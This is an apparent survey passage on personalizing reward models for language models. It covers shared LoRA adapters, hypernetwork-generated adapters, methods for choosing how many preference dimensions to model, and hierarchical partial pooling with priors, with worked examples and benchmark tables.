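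Adapters trained independently overlap in the way that a shared B requires. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) trained private adapters for tasks such as tagging movies and writing titles. They learned 32 output directions from some users' adapters, and these captured 54% to 68% of the squared size of other users' updates, compared with 0.8% for random directions. Directions learned from random partitions of the same size captured 14 to 21 points less, which is still far more than chance. Some of the overlap therefore probably comes from the task and the training procedure rather than shared tastes.

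### The guarantee for a shared matrix

Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much reward a user loses when the policy is trained on the learned reward model. The bound is proportional to the square root of a sum of errors. As with basis rewards, everyone's comparisons reduce the error in the shared part, B, but only a person's own comparisons reduce the error in their W_i. That error is roughly proportional to k × d_in divided by the number of comparisons they supplied. The remaining error comes from the parts of people's true updates that lie outside the best k shared directions, and more comparisons from the same people don't reduce it.

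The proof assumes that rewards change smoothly with the parameters, that the model can represent everyone's true reward with parameters of limited size, and that there are enough comparisons for the sample to reflect real differences between reward functions. People's true updates must vary substantially in all k directions, or the limit becomes very loose. The policy must also maximize the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. But the true updates don't have to share exactly k directions, whereas the theorem of Park, Liu and colleagues requires everyone's reward to be an exact combination of the same basis rewards.

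The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With k = 32 and an input of 4,096 numbers, k × d_in is 131,072 for a single matrix. The people in the experiment that follows supplied 5,373 comparisons each, so the ratio of k × d_in to comparisons per person is about 24. The limit is informative only when this ratio is small. In the theorem for basis rewards, the numerator of the corresponding ratio was only K. When the frozen matrix is square, sharing B still leaves at least half of the adapter parameters individual.

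### Shared adapters on five labelers

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the five most prolific TL;DR labelers, with 1,238 test comparisons from each. They added rank-32 adapters to the matrices that determine attention in two language models, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. They compared the method with one adapter for everyone, an independent adapter for each labeler, and an earlier design in which labelers share the first 70% of the layers and have their own versions of the rest. They trained every method for three passes over the data.

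Two variants of the shared adapter first fitted a single adapter to everyone's comparisons, one for two passes and the other for 0.3 of a pass, and then fitted the individual parts. Both beat all the baselines on both models. The best accuracy on Llama 3 was 74.65%, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. On GPT-J, it was 66.93%, compared with 66.13%. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and a different variant came first on each model, so the lead on GPT-J could easily be due to chance.

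Sharing matrix B was more accurate than sharing matrix A for all five labelers on both models. Earlier studies had shared A because A matrices trained on different data resembled each other more than B matrices did.

A lead of about one point is plausible for labelers who agree with the majority vote more than 80% of the time. But the baselines did not include user vectors or user weights, so the experiment can't show whether one of these lighter methods would have gained as much. It also can't show whether shared adapters help people with little data, because each labeler supplied about 280 times as many comparisons as the median PRISM participant.

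### Sharing across groups

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) shows more clearly how the value of sharing depends on the amount of data, but it models groups of people and explicitly does not aim to personalize for individuals. It does not use LoRA, and its reward model has the same form as LoRe's, but with one set of weights for each group instead of each user. It then uses the rewards to train a single policy to do as well as possible for the group with the lowest reward. MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method with the same aim, fits a separate reward model to each group.

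The researchers simulated a majority and a minority whose preferences partly overlap. In the film-review task, both groups like concise text, and the minority also wants it to be positive. In the maths task, both want correct answers, but the majority likes them brief and the minority likes step-by-step explanations. These are the minority's average scores for the resulting responses:

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared layer |
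|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped most when the minority had little data. On maths, separate models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, possibly because a shared layer restricts a group that has enough data of its own. However, the shared model's maths score fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority's share grew. More data from the minority shouldn't make its rewards harder to learn, so variation between training runs may explain part of the separate models' advantage.

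### Choosing or generating an adapter

Users can also share a pool of adapters. In *CoPL*, the user's vector selects one of eight adapters in each layer. Users with the same simulated preferences tended to get the same adapter, but some adapters were never used because nothing in training encouraged spreading users evenly across them.

Sui and colleagues propose a finer-grained pool called LINEUP, with 32 shared updates of rank 4. LINEUP uses the person's history to select candidate updates and the current request to help choose and weight four of them, whose sum has rank at most 16. Eight numbers fitted to each person then control a small correction to the model's hidden states. For 1,024 users, LINEUP needs about 151 MB, nearly all of it shared, compared with 8.6 GB for private adapters.

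Another option is to generate the adapter with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) introduced P2P, which turns a person's written profile or history into an adapter without training on that person. The hypernetwork in *WASP* (2026) has a vector for each part of the adapter in each layer. It updates these vectors by attending to the person's history, then decodes them into A and B. Training adjusts only the hypernetwork, and an extra loss term favours adapters that improve on the unpersonalized model. Giving everyone the same helpful adapter could also lower that loss, so it is still useful to test the effect of swapping two people's histories. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler design in which everyone shares the same A and B, and an inferred user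 vector modulates the update.

If the hypernetwork's input is a vector of eight numbers, the adapters it can produce form a family with at most eight dimensions, even if each adapter contains millions of numbers. This limit reduces overfitting, but someone whose tastes are unlike those of anyone in the training data may get an unsuitable adapter. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compares its generated adapters with a single adapter for everyone, which is the minimum that a personalized method should beat. It also compares them with a shared adapter of the same kind plus the person's examples in the prompt, and with adapters fitted to each person by gradient descent, starting from the shared one.

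Sui and colleagues compared several designs on LaMP, a benchmark that tests how well a model predicts or imitates a person's output from their history. All the methods used Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Numbers fitted to each person | Movie tags, accuracy | News categories, accuracy | Product ratings, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapted model for everyone | 0 | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.221 |
| The same model with history in the prompt | 0 | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.216 |
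| Generated adapter (P2P) | 0 | 52.1% | 80.4% | 0.215 |
| Private adapter | 4.19 million | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.181 |
| LINEUP | 8 | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.152 |

Private adapters clearly beat generated ones on movie tags and product ratings. The two were nearly equal on news categories, where putting the person's history in the prompt beat both. LINEUP did best on all three of these tasks and on the benchmark's three writing tasks, though its own developers ran the comparison.

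The eight fitted numbers account for little of LINEUP's lead. On movie tags, removing the correction they control lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, to 63.4%. Ignoring the current request when choosing among the shared updates lowered it to 58.5%, and drawing each person's candidates at random lowered it to 49.7%. Most of the benefit came from choosing suitable shared updates, and some of that benefit came from matching them to the request rather than to the person.

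LINEUP also did better with limited history. With one past item per person, it scored 80.6% on news categories, compared with 79.3% for private adapters, which reached 80.1% with full histories. In these tasks, the adapters learn from correct answers, which usually carry more information than a choice between two responses. Private adapters could therefore need even more examples when they learn from comparisons.

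### When an adapter is worth fitting

An adapter with millions of parameters can usually fit a person's comparisons even when they don't reflect a consistent taste. Training briefly from a good starting point limits this overfitting. In the TL;DR experiment, three passes over the data took only about 630 parameter updates, too few for most adapters to move far from where they started.

Per-user adapters can overfit for some people even when average accuracy is good. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) trained a separate rank-8 reward adapter for each of the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories in several writing tasks. Each adapter predicted how closely a response would match the user's own text, measured by shared words and phrases. For product reviews, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the true scores, compared with 0.40 for a single model trained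 on everyone. But for 25% of users the correlation was below 0.1, because their adapters gave nearly the same score to every response. The single model had no such failures, and it was better at picking the best of several responses.

The failures were most common among users whose candidate responses differed little in quality, which gave the adapters little to learn from. Zhang and He fixed the problem by having each adapter also predict the variance of its error, which reduces the influence of examples it can't predict. The share of users affected fell from 15% to zero on average across five tasks. This fix uses numerical scores, so a model trained on comparisons would need a different version. The researchers tested only users with long histories.

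Separate models also seem to be sensitive to mistaken choices in their training data. For ten simulated users from each group, *CoPL* trained individual reward models on choices predicted by its graph, about 10% to 15% of which were wrong. With two groups, these models scored 58.1%, below the population model's 61.8%, while models trained on correct choices for a whole group scored 64.5%. People who flip 11% of their choices would produce a similar error rate, although their mistakes would probably be more random than the graph's.

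The same study also compared the pool of adapters with a lighter method, a soft token, on equal data. Using the soft token instead lowered the score by 1.1 points with two groups and 0.3 with four, while the soft token's own results varied between runs by 0.9 and 0.3 points, respectively. So with 8 or 16 comparisons per person, choosing among adapters added little to a good user vector. The best evidence for individually fitted adapters in reward models comes from labelers with thousands of comparisons each, and even there the gain was about one point.

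Developers with that much data can test whether an adapter has learned a person's taste by training a second adapter on the same number of comparisons from randomly chosen people, with the same starting point and number of updates. If both adapters predict the person's held-out choices equally well, the improvement came from the extra training.

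## Choosing how many dimensions to allow

Basis rewards, prototypes, vector banks and shared adapters all require developers to decide how many components people will share. A model with too few can't represent some tastes, but if there are too many, a person's comparisons can't determine that person's weights on them. Researchers have estimated the number by adding components until held-out accuracy stops rising, by examining the spectrum of people's choices or rewards, and by counting the categories needed to cover people's reasons. Their estimates range from about six to about a hundred, largely because these methods measure different things.

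### Adding components until accuracy stops rising

An extra component never makes the best possible fit to the training comparisons worse, so only held-out comparisons can show whether it helps. It also gives every person another weight to estimate, and errors in the weights make predictions worse. If ordinary logistic regression estimates a person's K weights from n comparisons, these errors raise the average loss on new comparisons by roughly

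K / (2n)

as long as n is much larger than K. At the median PRISM participant's 19 comparisons, each weight costs about 0.026. To make up for this, a component has to raise the probability that the model typically gives to the person's choice from, say, 60% to 61.6%. With 100 comparisons, a rise to 60.3% is enough. The best number of components therefore grows with the amount of data per person, even if people's tastes stay the same. A penalty on the weights reduces the cost of an extra component.

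The number of dimensions is a setting to tune in all three basis-reward methods. Shenfeld and colleagues gave PReF 40 answers from each new user and found little improvement beyond six basis rewards. Barreto and colleagues needed 32 or more features to stay accurate when their simulated users had very different tastes. Bose and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a number of basis rewards between 2 and 50 for LoRe, but don't report which numbers they chose.

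The number of training users sets an upper limit on the number of dimensions. Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many features can turn into a separate reward model for each person. If there are as many basis rewards as users, each user can have their own, and the model no longer has to learn what users share. LoRe had 20 training users on TL;DR, so values of 20 or more in the range from 2 to 50 would have allowed this.

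### Reading the number from a spectrum

The spectrum describes how people differ without requiring a new model for each candidate number of dimensions. Computing it starts with the same table of +1s and −1s as PReF's initialization, with users as rows and pairs of responses as columns. The cells can instead hold the difference between the rewards that a fitted model gives the two responses for each user. Subtracting each column's average removes what the population shares and leaves the differences between people.

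A singular value decomposition then writes the table as a sum of patterns. Each pattern is a set of scores for the pairs, multiplied by how strongly each user follows it, and its singular value measures its size. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank. In real data almost all of them are nonzero, so a more useful measure is the effective rank, which gives small patterns less weight. It is the exponential of the entropy of the normalized singular values:

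effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

For singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the shares pᵢ are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their entropy is 1.21, so the effective rank is exp(1.21), or about 3.4. Four equal values would give 4, and a single nonzero value would give 1. Some analyses normalize the squared singular values instead, which lowers the result here to 2.3, so effective ranks are comparable only if they use the same definition.

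Careless choices inflate the effective rank. Suppose 100 users judge the same 1,000 pairs, and half of them make the opposite choice from the other half on every pair. The table of choices has rank one, and its only nonzero singular value is √(100 × 1,000) = 316. If everyone flips 11% of their choices at random, this value falls to about 247 and nearly a hundred others appear, ranging from about 13 to 26. Together, these smaller values make up most of the sum of the singular values, and the effective rank rises from 1 to more than 80.

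The developer can shuffle the data to see how large a singular value can get by chance. For each pair, the developer randomly reassigns the choices among the people who made them. This preserves how the population split on each pair but destroys any consistency in one person's choices across pairs. In the example, the shuffled table has an effective rank of about 98 and a largest singular value of about 42. Only one singular value in the real table exceeds 42, so this method gives the correct count of one dimension.

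This threshold is a little too strict, because shuffling also turns the real pattern into noise. A weaker real pattern with a singular value of 35 would go unnoticed. Removing the first pattern from the table and shuffling what remains lowers the threshold to about 26.

Shenfeld and colleagues used a simpler rule. They looked for the elbow in the singular values of their training choices, the point after which the values fall only slowly. The elbow roughly matched the number of basis rewards at which PReF stopped improving, and they suggest using it instead of testing many numbers. But people can disagree about where the elbow is, whereas shuffling gives a definite threshold.

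Both rules need many people to have judged the same pairs. If most cells are empty, the developer can fit a per-user model with a generous number of components and use it to compute everyone's rewards on a common set of pairs. The spectrum of those rewards can't have more nonzero values than the model has components, and any penalty on the weights shrinks the weaker patterns. In PRISM, each column holds only one person's judgment, so there is nothing to shuffle within it, and shuffling user labels across the whole dataset would mix up topics as well as tastes.

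### Principal components of responses

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with the features that a frozen reward model computes for each response, which are 2,048 numbers for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each of 550,000 comparisons, they subtracted the rejected response's features from the chosen one's. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to these differences and used each component as a basis reward. To adapt to a new kind of preference, they weighted the first 100 components by how well each one predicted a few examples of it.

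One test covered five kinds of preference, including humor and scientific rigor, with five examples of each. A single reward scored 71.4% on average, and weighted principal components scored 90.0%. But 100 random directions, weighted the same way, scored 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having many directions to choose from. The principal components had a clearer advantage with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where they scored 93.1% and random directions scored at most 87.5%. With the Gemma model, accuracy stopped improving beyond 100 components. With only three examples, fewer components could give better results.

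The comparisons did not identify users, so the analysis measured how responses differ. The figure of 100 is therefore not a count of the ways people differ. Enough comparisons from a single person would also produce 2,048 components. Some of the largest components could represent qualities that everyone likes equally.

Luo and colleagues also derive a link between principal components and the weights of an ordinary reward model, but they assume that the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses average zero. A population model depends on this average. If it is zero, the weights that minimize the logistic loss are all zero.

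*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) also judges dimensions by how much of the variation among responses they capture. The researchers set the number of dimensions for chatbot responses at 15, and a language model named them. These dimensions captured about 6% of the variation, a seventh of what 15 principal components would.

### Counting people's reasons

Another approach is to count the categories needed to cover the reasons behind people's choices. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, started with 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question and choose between two models' answers. They had GPT-4o list the likely reasons for each choice, which produced 4,469 different reasons. GPT-4o then grouped these in batches into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the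 21 that applied to at least 1% of the comparisons. The most common were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%). Most comparisons had two reasons.

The number of categories depends heavily on the cutoff. A cutoff of 2% would have left 13 instead of 21. Vodrahalli and colleagues state that the 21 categories represent more than 89% of the 4,469 reasons, but the counts they list for each category add up to only 2,752, or 62%. Elsewhere they describe the 89% as a share of the dataset, which could be true if the reasons left out were rare.

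To check the reasons, the researchers recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 comparisons. They told these raters which response most people preferred and asked them to tick every reason that applied. Each list had five specific reasons and an "other reason(s)" option. GPT-4o had given one of the five for that comparison, and the researchers drew the other four from the same category, the same topic, both, or the whole collection. The raters ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time.

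Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of real human preferences, but their test can't show this because the raters never saw the categories. It shows that the raters usually found GPT-4o's reasons plausible. The raters were also explaining other people's choices, and anyone who found a plausible reason on the list had little need to also tick "other reason(s)".

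People can differ in fewer independent dimensions than there are reasons for their choices, so even a complete list of reasons would not give the number of dimensions. Suppose accuracy, thoroughness and conciseness explain every choice, everyone gives accuracy a weight of 1, and anyone who gives thoroughness a weight of t gives conciseness a weight of −t. People then differ in only one dimension, because t determines all three of a person's weights.

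Counting categories can also underestimate the number of dimensions. Two people may both want clarity, but one may mean plain words and the other numbered steps. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not use user identities, so they could not see which reasons vary together from person to person. Their categories describe only what people want in general.

### Simulated users have the number built in

Simulated users can't show how many dimensions are needed to model real people's preferences. PersonalLLM defines each simulated user's reward as a weighted sum of ten reward models, so the rewards span at most ten dimensions. Because each user's weights add up to one, the differences between users span at most nine. A method that finds ten components in these data has only recovered the number of reward models the experimenters chose.

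Planting a known number of dimensions in the data is still useful for testing a method of counting them, and such tests show that accuracy curves can suggest too many or too few. Barreto and colleagues built their users from 13 likes and dislikes, but the model did best with at least 32 features. The learned features were probably imperfect versions of the real ones, and extra features made up for some of the errors. Eldagla and colleagues planted ten axes but saw accuracy level off by four components, perhaps because the weaker axes rarely changed which response scored higher.

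| Study | Source of the preferences | What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Language models playing PRISM participants | Basis rewards before improvement slows | About 6 |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | GPT-4o's explanations of pooled choices | Categories of reasons | 21 |
| Barreto and colleagues | Simulated users with 13 likes and dislikes | Features needed for good accuracy | 32 or more |
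| Luo and colleagues | Pooled comparisons without user identities | Components before accuracy levels off | About 100 |

None of these numbers comes from measuring how real people differ from one another. The number has hardly mattered on real people's labelled choices. PAL did about equally well on TL;DR with one, five and ten prototypes, and Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from using more than one component on Community Alignment. A model with no individual components may be the best choice for such data.

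### A procedure for choosing the number

Developers who know which comparisons came from which person can choose the number as follows.

1. Fit a good population model and include it among the candidates as the model with zero components.
2. Set aside some users for validation and others for a final test. Split each person's comparisons by conversation, so that responses to one prompt don't end up in both the support set and the held-out comparisons.
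3. If many people judged the same pairs, compute the spectrum and count the singular values that exceed those of shuffled data. Repeat the shuffle about 100 times and use a threshold that only 5% of the shuffled tables exceed. The count suggests which candidates to concentrate on. If no value passes the threshold, the data contain no detectable pattern of individual differences on those pairs.
4. Train models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 components, keeping the number well below the number of training users. Use several random starts and tune the penalty separately for each number. Non-negative weights that add up to one may need one more component than signed weights.
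5. Adapt each model to the validation users with as many comparisons as real users will supply, then measure the average logistic loss on their other comparisons. The loss is more sensitive than accuracy because it also reflects how confident each prediction was.
6. Choose the smallest number whose loss is within one standard error of the lowest. If four components give a loss of 0.611 and two give 0.615, and the standard error of the difference is 0.005, choose two. Calculate the standard error from the variation between users, because one person's comparisons are not independent of each other.
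7. Give each validation user another person's support set and adapt the model again. Any advantage over zero components should disappear. If it remains, it did not come from learning individual tastes.
8. Measure the chosen model once on the test users.

The best number of dimensions is likely to be smaller for users with less data. If some users will supply five comparisons and others 500, developers should therefore repeat steps 5 and 6 for several support set sizes.

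## Balancing one person's data against the population's

One lesson from recommender systems was to adjust the population average less for people with less data. Partial pooling does this by estimating each person's weights as a compromise between the weights that fit their own choices and those typical of the population.

### The hierarchical model

The usual way to set this up is to treat each person's weights as a random departure from a population mean:

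w_u = μ + b_u, where b_u follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance Σ

μ holds the population's mean weights, and b_u holds person u's deviations from them. The diagonal of Σ describes how much people vary on each weight, and the other entries describe which deviations tend to go together. The model is hierarchical because it estimates μ and Σ from everyone's data and then uses them to estimate each person's weights. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, makes the same split into mean and deviation.

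If Σ is zero, everyone's weights equal μ. This is complete pooling, or a population model. If Σ is unlimited, each person's weights depend only on their own data, which is no pooling. Any Σ in between gives partial pooling.

The correlations in Σ let evidence about one taste change the estimate of another. Suppose that liking short answers and liking plain words vary equally across people and have a correlation of 0.8. If someone's choices raise the estimate of their liking for short answers by 1, the estimate for plain words rises by 0.8, even if none of their comparisons involved plain words.

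### The shrinkage formula

The compromise is easiest to see with a single weight that we can measure directly, but with noise. If a person has n measurements, the best estimate is:

estimate = B × own average + (1 − B) × population mean, where B = τ² / (τ² + σ² / n)

τ² is the variance between people and σ² is the noise variance of one measurement. Suppose the population mean is 0.5, τ² is 0.25, σ² is 4 and the person's average is −1. After four measurements, the noise variance of their average is 4 / 4 = 1, so B, the weight on their average, is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The estimate is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. After 64 measurements with the same average, B is 0.8 and the estimate is −0.7.

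The last three columns show the average squared error across people if we use only each person's own average, only the population mean, or the formula.

| Measurements | B | Estimate | Error, no pooling | Error, complete pooling | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 64 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

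With four measurements, the person's own average has four times the expected squared error of the population mean. The population mean carries as much weight as σ² / τ² = 16 measurements, and partial pooling helps most when the person has about that many. These results assume that we know the population mean and both variances.

### Learning how alike people are

Researchers in health and the behavioural sciences have long used models of this kind to analyse data already collected. *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) develops a practical version for a system that has to act while it is still learning. The system is a phone app that suggests short walks and counts the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. Two people in the same recorded circumstances can respond differently because sensors miss things such as whether someone is caring for a relative. In the pilot study,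 the algorithm could act only about 100 times per person in 90 days, so it could learn little from any one person's data.

As data arrive, the method uses empirical Bayes to re-estimate Σ and the noise variance, choosing the values that make everyone's rewards so far most probable after averaging over the weights each person might have. The more people differ in how they respond, the larger the estimated Σ, so the method pools less and relies more on each person's own data.

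Tomkins and colleagues simulated 32 users in two groups. A walking suggestion was the best action in 75% of situations for one group and 25% for the other. Complete pooling treated the groups almost identically, sending the suggestion 49% and 46% of the time. Separate models for each user could distinguish between users but learned slowly. Partial pooling did better than complete pooling when users differed, learned faster than separate models, and matched complete pooling when users were alike. Their pilot of only ten participants tested whether the method could run in a live trial, not whether it improved health.

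Σ needs more care than the other settings. As Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020) note in *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data*, an earlier version of the study, data soon outweigh a poor initial guess about the population mean, but Σ continues to control how much the model pools data across users. It hardly affects someone with hundreds of measurements, but it matters for every new user, who starts with none.

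### When the data are choices

A reward model learns from choices rather than measurements, so there is no average to put into the formula. Suppose two responses differ by Δ on one basis reward, and a person picks the first with probability p. The choice provides p(1 − p)Δ² of information about the person's weight on that reward, as much as a measurement with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)Δ²). If Δ is 1 and p is 0.5, the noise variance is 4, as in the example. If Δ is 1 and p is 0.9, it is about 11, because the choice is more predictable. If Δ is 0, the choice provides no information about this weight.

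The estimate also has no simple formula. Suppose someone compares four pairs with Δ = 1 and always chooses the lower-scoring response. Without a prior, no finite weight fits best, because a more negative weight always makes these choices more probable. With the prior from the example, the most probable weight is 0.

Predictions should allow for uncertainty about the person too. If the reward gap between two responses has mean m and variance v, an approximation by the physicist David MacKay gives the probability of choosing the first as:

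σ(m / √(1 + πv / 8))

In the earlier 70/30 example, people's reward gaps have a mean of 0.88 and a variance of about 4.1. The mean alone gives a 71% probability that a new user will choose response A. The approximation gives 63%, and the true figure is 66%. For a new user, the model should therefore average its predictions over the whole population instead of making one prediction from the average weights.

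There are three common ways to fit such a model. Penalized likelihood finds the most probable weights for a given Σ. It is fast, but it can't also estimate Σ, because shrinking Σ and all the deviations towards zero together would raise the objective without limit. Developers can choose Σ separately, by empirical Bayes or by testing on held-out comparisons. Variational inference fits a simple distribution, usually a normal one, to each person's weights. An encoder can compute this distribution, as in VPL. This method works for many users but often understates the uncertainty. Sampling draws many plausible combinations of μ, Σ and everyone's weights. It represents the uncertainty best, but is practical only when the basis rewards are fixed and each person has a modest number of weights.

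### A ridge penalty is a prior

If all deviations are independent and have variance τ², penalized likelihood minimizes:

loss = sum of log(1 + exp(−(μ + b_u) · Δ)) + γ × sum of ‖b_u‖², where γ = 1 / (2τ²)

Here Δ is the vector of differences between the chosen and rejected responses. The second term is a ridge penalty on each person's deviation from the mean, so tuning γ amounts to estimating how much people differ. Fitting a new user with a few gradient steps from a learned starting point has a similar effect, because the weights can't move far from that point.

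*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this penalty in a mixed-effects reward model for image generation. A shared model scores each image on 50 dimensions, and each person's weights are a global vector plus a personal deviation. The paper tests this on 631 users of Pick-a-Pic, a website where people write prompts and choose between generated images. Accuracy peaked at about 77.3% with γ = 0.03 and fell to 74.7% with γ = 1. By the formula, these penalties correspond to variances of about 17 and 0.5. Using a single variance for all 50 dimensions is crude, because it ignores correlations and the fact that people vary more on some dimensions than on others.

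Personal weights raised accuracy from 69.5% to 77.1%, a much larger gain than studies of real people have found for text. People may differ more in their taste in images than in text. But Bai and colleagues describe holding out pairs rather than prompts, so comparisons from one prompt could have appeared in both the training and test data, which would inflate the gain.

The experiment gives less evidence about partial pooling, because Bai and colleagues did not test a version with no pooling. The version without mixed effects, which scored 76.7%, also pulled each person's weights towards a global vector, and differed only in fitting that vector beforehand. Fitting everything together gained 1.1 points for people with 21 to 30 training pairs and 0.7 for those with 31 to 60, but nothing for those with 11 to 20, who should benefit most from pooling.

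### Variational reward factorization

Fitting with a ridge penalty gives each person one set of weights but no estimate of how reliable those weights are. Lee and colleagues address this with variational reward factorization (VRF), which represents each person as a normal distribution over vectors of 64 numbers.

VRF uses an encoder to turn each comparison in the person's support set into a normal distribution, then multiplies these distributions together, so comparisons with smaller variances count for more. In one dimension, combining a comparison that has mean 1 and variance 1 with one that has mean −1 and variance 1/3 gives a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The shrinkage formula weights the population and the person's data in the same way.

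Lee and colleagues intend the variance to reflect both how little data a person has and how varied their preferences are. But the encoder processes each comparison separately, and every extra comparison lowers the combined variance. In the example, the two means disagree, but the variance is as low as it would be if they agreed. Conflicting choices therefore can't increase VRF's uncertainty about a person.

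Each basis reward also has a normal distribution in the same space. The closer it is to the person's distribution, the larger the person's weight on that basis reward. The distance depends on both the means and the standard deviations, so someone with few comparisons tends to match basis rewards with wide distributions. These need not represent average tastes, so the effect differs from shrinking towards the population mean.

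VRF then predicts choices with MacKay's approximation, where m and v are the mean and variance of the gaps between two responses on the basis rewards, weighted by the person's weights. Suppose someone weights two basis rewards equally, and the gaps are 3 on one and −1 on the other. Then m is 1, v is 4 and the predicted probability is 65%, compared with 73% if v is ignored. Here v measures how much the gap varies across the basis rewards, so it would be the same for a new user assigned equal weights and for someone whose thousand choices had shown that they weight the two equally.

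Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 0.6 billion parameters for every method. These are the accuracies on unseen users, with 150 comparisons per seen user on TL;DR:

| Data | Population model | PAL | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 90.5% | 89.3% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| TL;DR | 60.4% | 60.6% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | 60.2% | 60.8% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

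VRF made about half as many errors as the population model on simulated users, but beat it by only 2.0 and 1.4 points on real people, where results varied by about one point between runs. LoRe had clearly beaten the population model on PersonalLLM when Bose and colleagues tested it, but did worse than the population model here, so the baselines' results again depend on who ran them.

VRF's largest lead over PAL on PRISM, 1.9 points, came when new users supplied just one comparison. One comparison reveals little about a user, so most of that lead probably comes from better default predictions. Without the adjustment for v, VRF's average accuracy across seen and unseen PRISM users fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the population model's 60.1%.

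VRF's predicted probabilities were also more realistic on PRISM, where the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often those predictions came true was 2.7 points, compared with 8.4 for the population model. On TL;DR with 150 comparisons per seen user, VRF was slightly worse, at 12.2 points compared with 11.6. Dividing all the population model's scores by a suitable constant could also have made it less overconfident, so the improvement on PRISM may not come from modelling how uncertain each person's weights are.

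### Priors written by a language model

A new service has no earlier users from whom to estimate μ and Σ. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) obtains a prior from a language model instead. The researchers prompted the model for estimates, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, then used a formula to convert these into mean weights and set every variance to 1. They tested the prior on seven datasets of people's choices between options such as cars, credit cards or ways to travel, and compared it with hierarchical models fitted by sampling to other people's choices.

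Before a new user had made any choices, the language model's prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a prior centred on zero. Hierarchical models fitted to data from all the available people were usually more accurate still. For trips in London, the best one was 78.3% accurate, compared with 61.9% for the language model's prior. Arcanjo and colleagues also fitted hierarchical models to smaller surveys to find how many people's data they needed to match the prior. Measured by logistic loss, they needed between 6 and 38 people, depending on the dataset. Measured by accuracy, they needed about six or fewer on every dataset except beer, where they needed about 65. On most datasets, telling the language model about the individual user improved the prior only slightly over one based on the task alone.

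The researchers then exchanged the means and covariances of the two priors. The effect on learning was largest for credit cards and beer:

| Mean | Covariance | Credit cards, no choices | Credit cards, 11 choices | Beer, no choices | Beer, 5 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Equal variances | 62.7% | 70.9% | 48.2% | 73.6% |
| Language model | Hierarchical model | 63.7% | 77.5% | 47.1% | 78.4% |
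| Hierarchical model | Equal variances | 74.3% | 75.4% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Hierarchical model | Hierarchical model | 74.1% | 77.9% | 46.1% | 78.3% |

The covariance made almost no difference at first, but it largely determined how much the model learned from each choice. With a good covariance, the model caught up after 11 choices even when it started from the language model's poor mean for credit cards.

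The language model could not supply a good covariance. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each answer, the ranges were far too narrow. On their development dataset, they had to make the ranges about 16 times wider before learning with the resulting prior was as fast as with an equal-variance prior.

This approach would suit handwritten features such as length better than learned basis rewards, which have no fixed meaning.

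### When the prior is wrong

A normal prior has a single peak, so it gives low probability to users far from the mean. Suppose the reward gap, the reward for response A minus the reward for response B, is 2.2 for 95% of users and −2.2 for the other 5%. The normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a mean of 1.98 and a variance of 0.92. If a user in the minority chooses B over A on four similar pairs, the most probable gap for that user under this prior is still slightly above zero, so the model still scores A higher.

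A prior with two peaks, one for each group, would adapt much faster. After two choices of B, it would give an 81% probability that the user belongs to the minority, and after four, more than 99%. But the model has to identify the groups first. A sample of 100 people would include only about five from this minority, and the model could also identify groups that don't exist.

VRF uses a prior with several peaks, one for each basis reward. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with a standard normal distribution, average accuracy fell by 3.6 points on PersonalLLM, 1.8 on TL;DR and 1.6 on PRISM. On PersonalLLM and PRISM, the normal prior was worse than no prior. But the normal prior's mean and variance were fixed, and one fitted to the data might have performed better.

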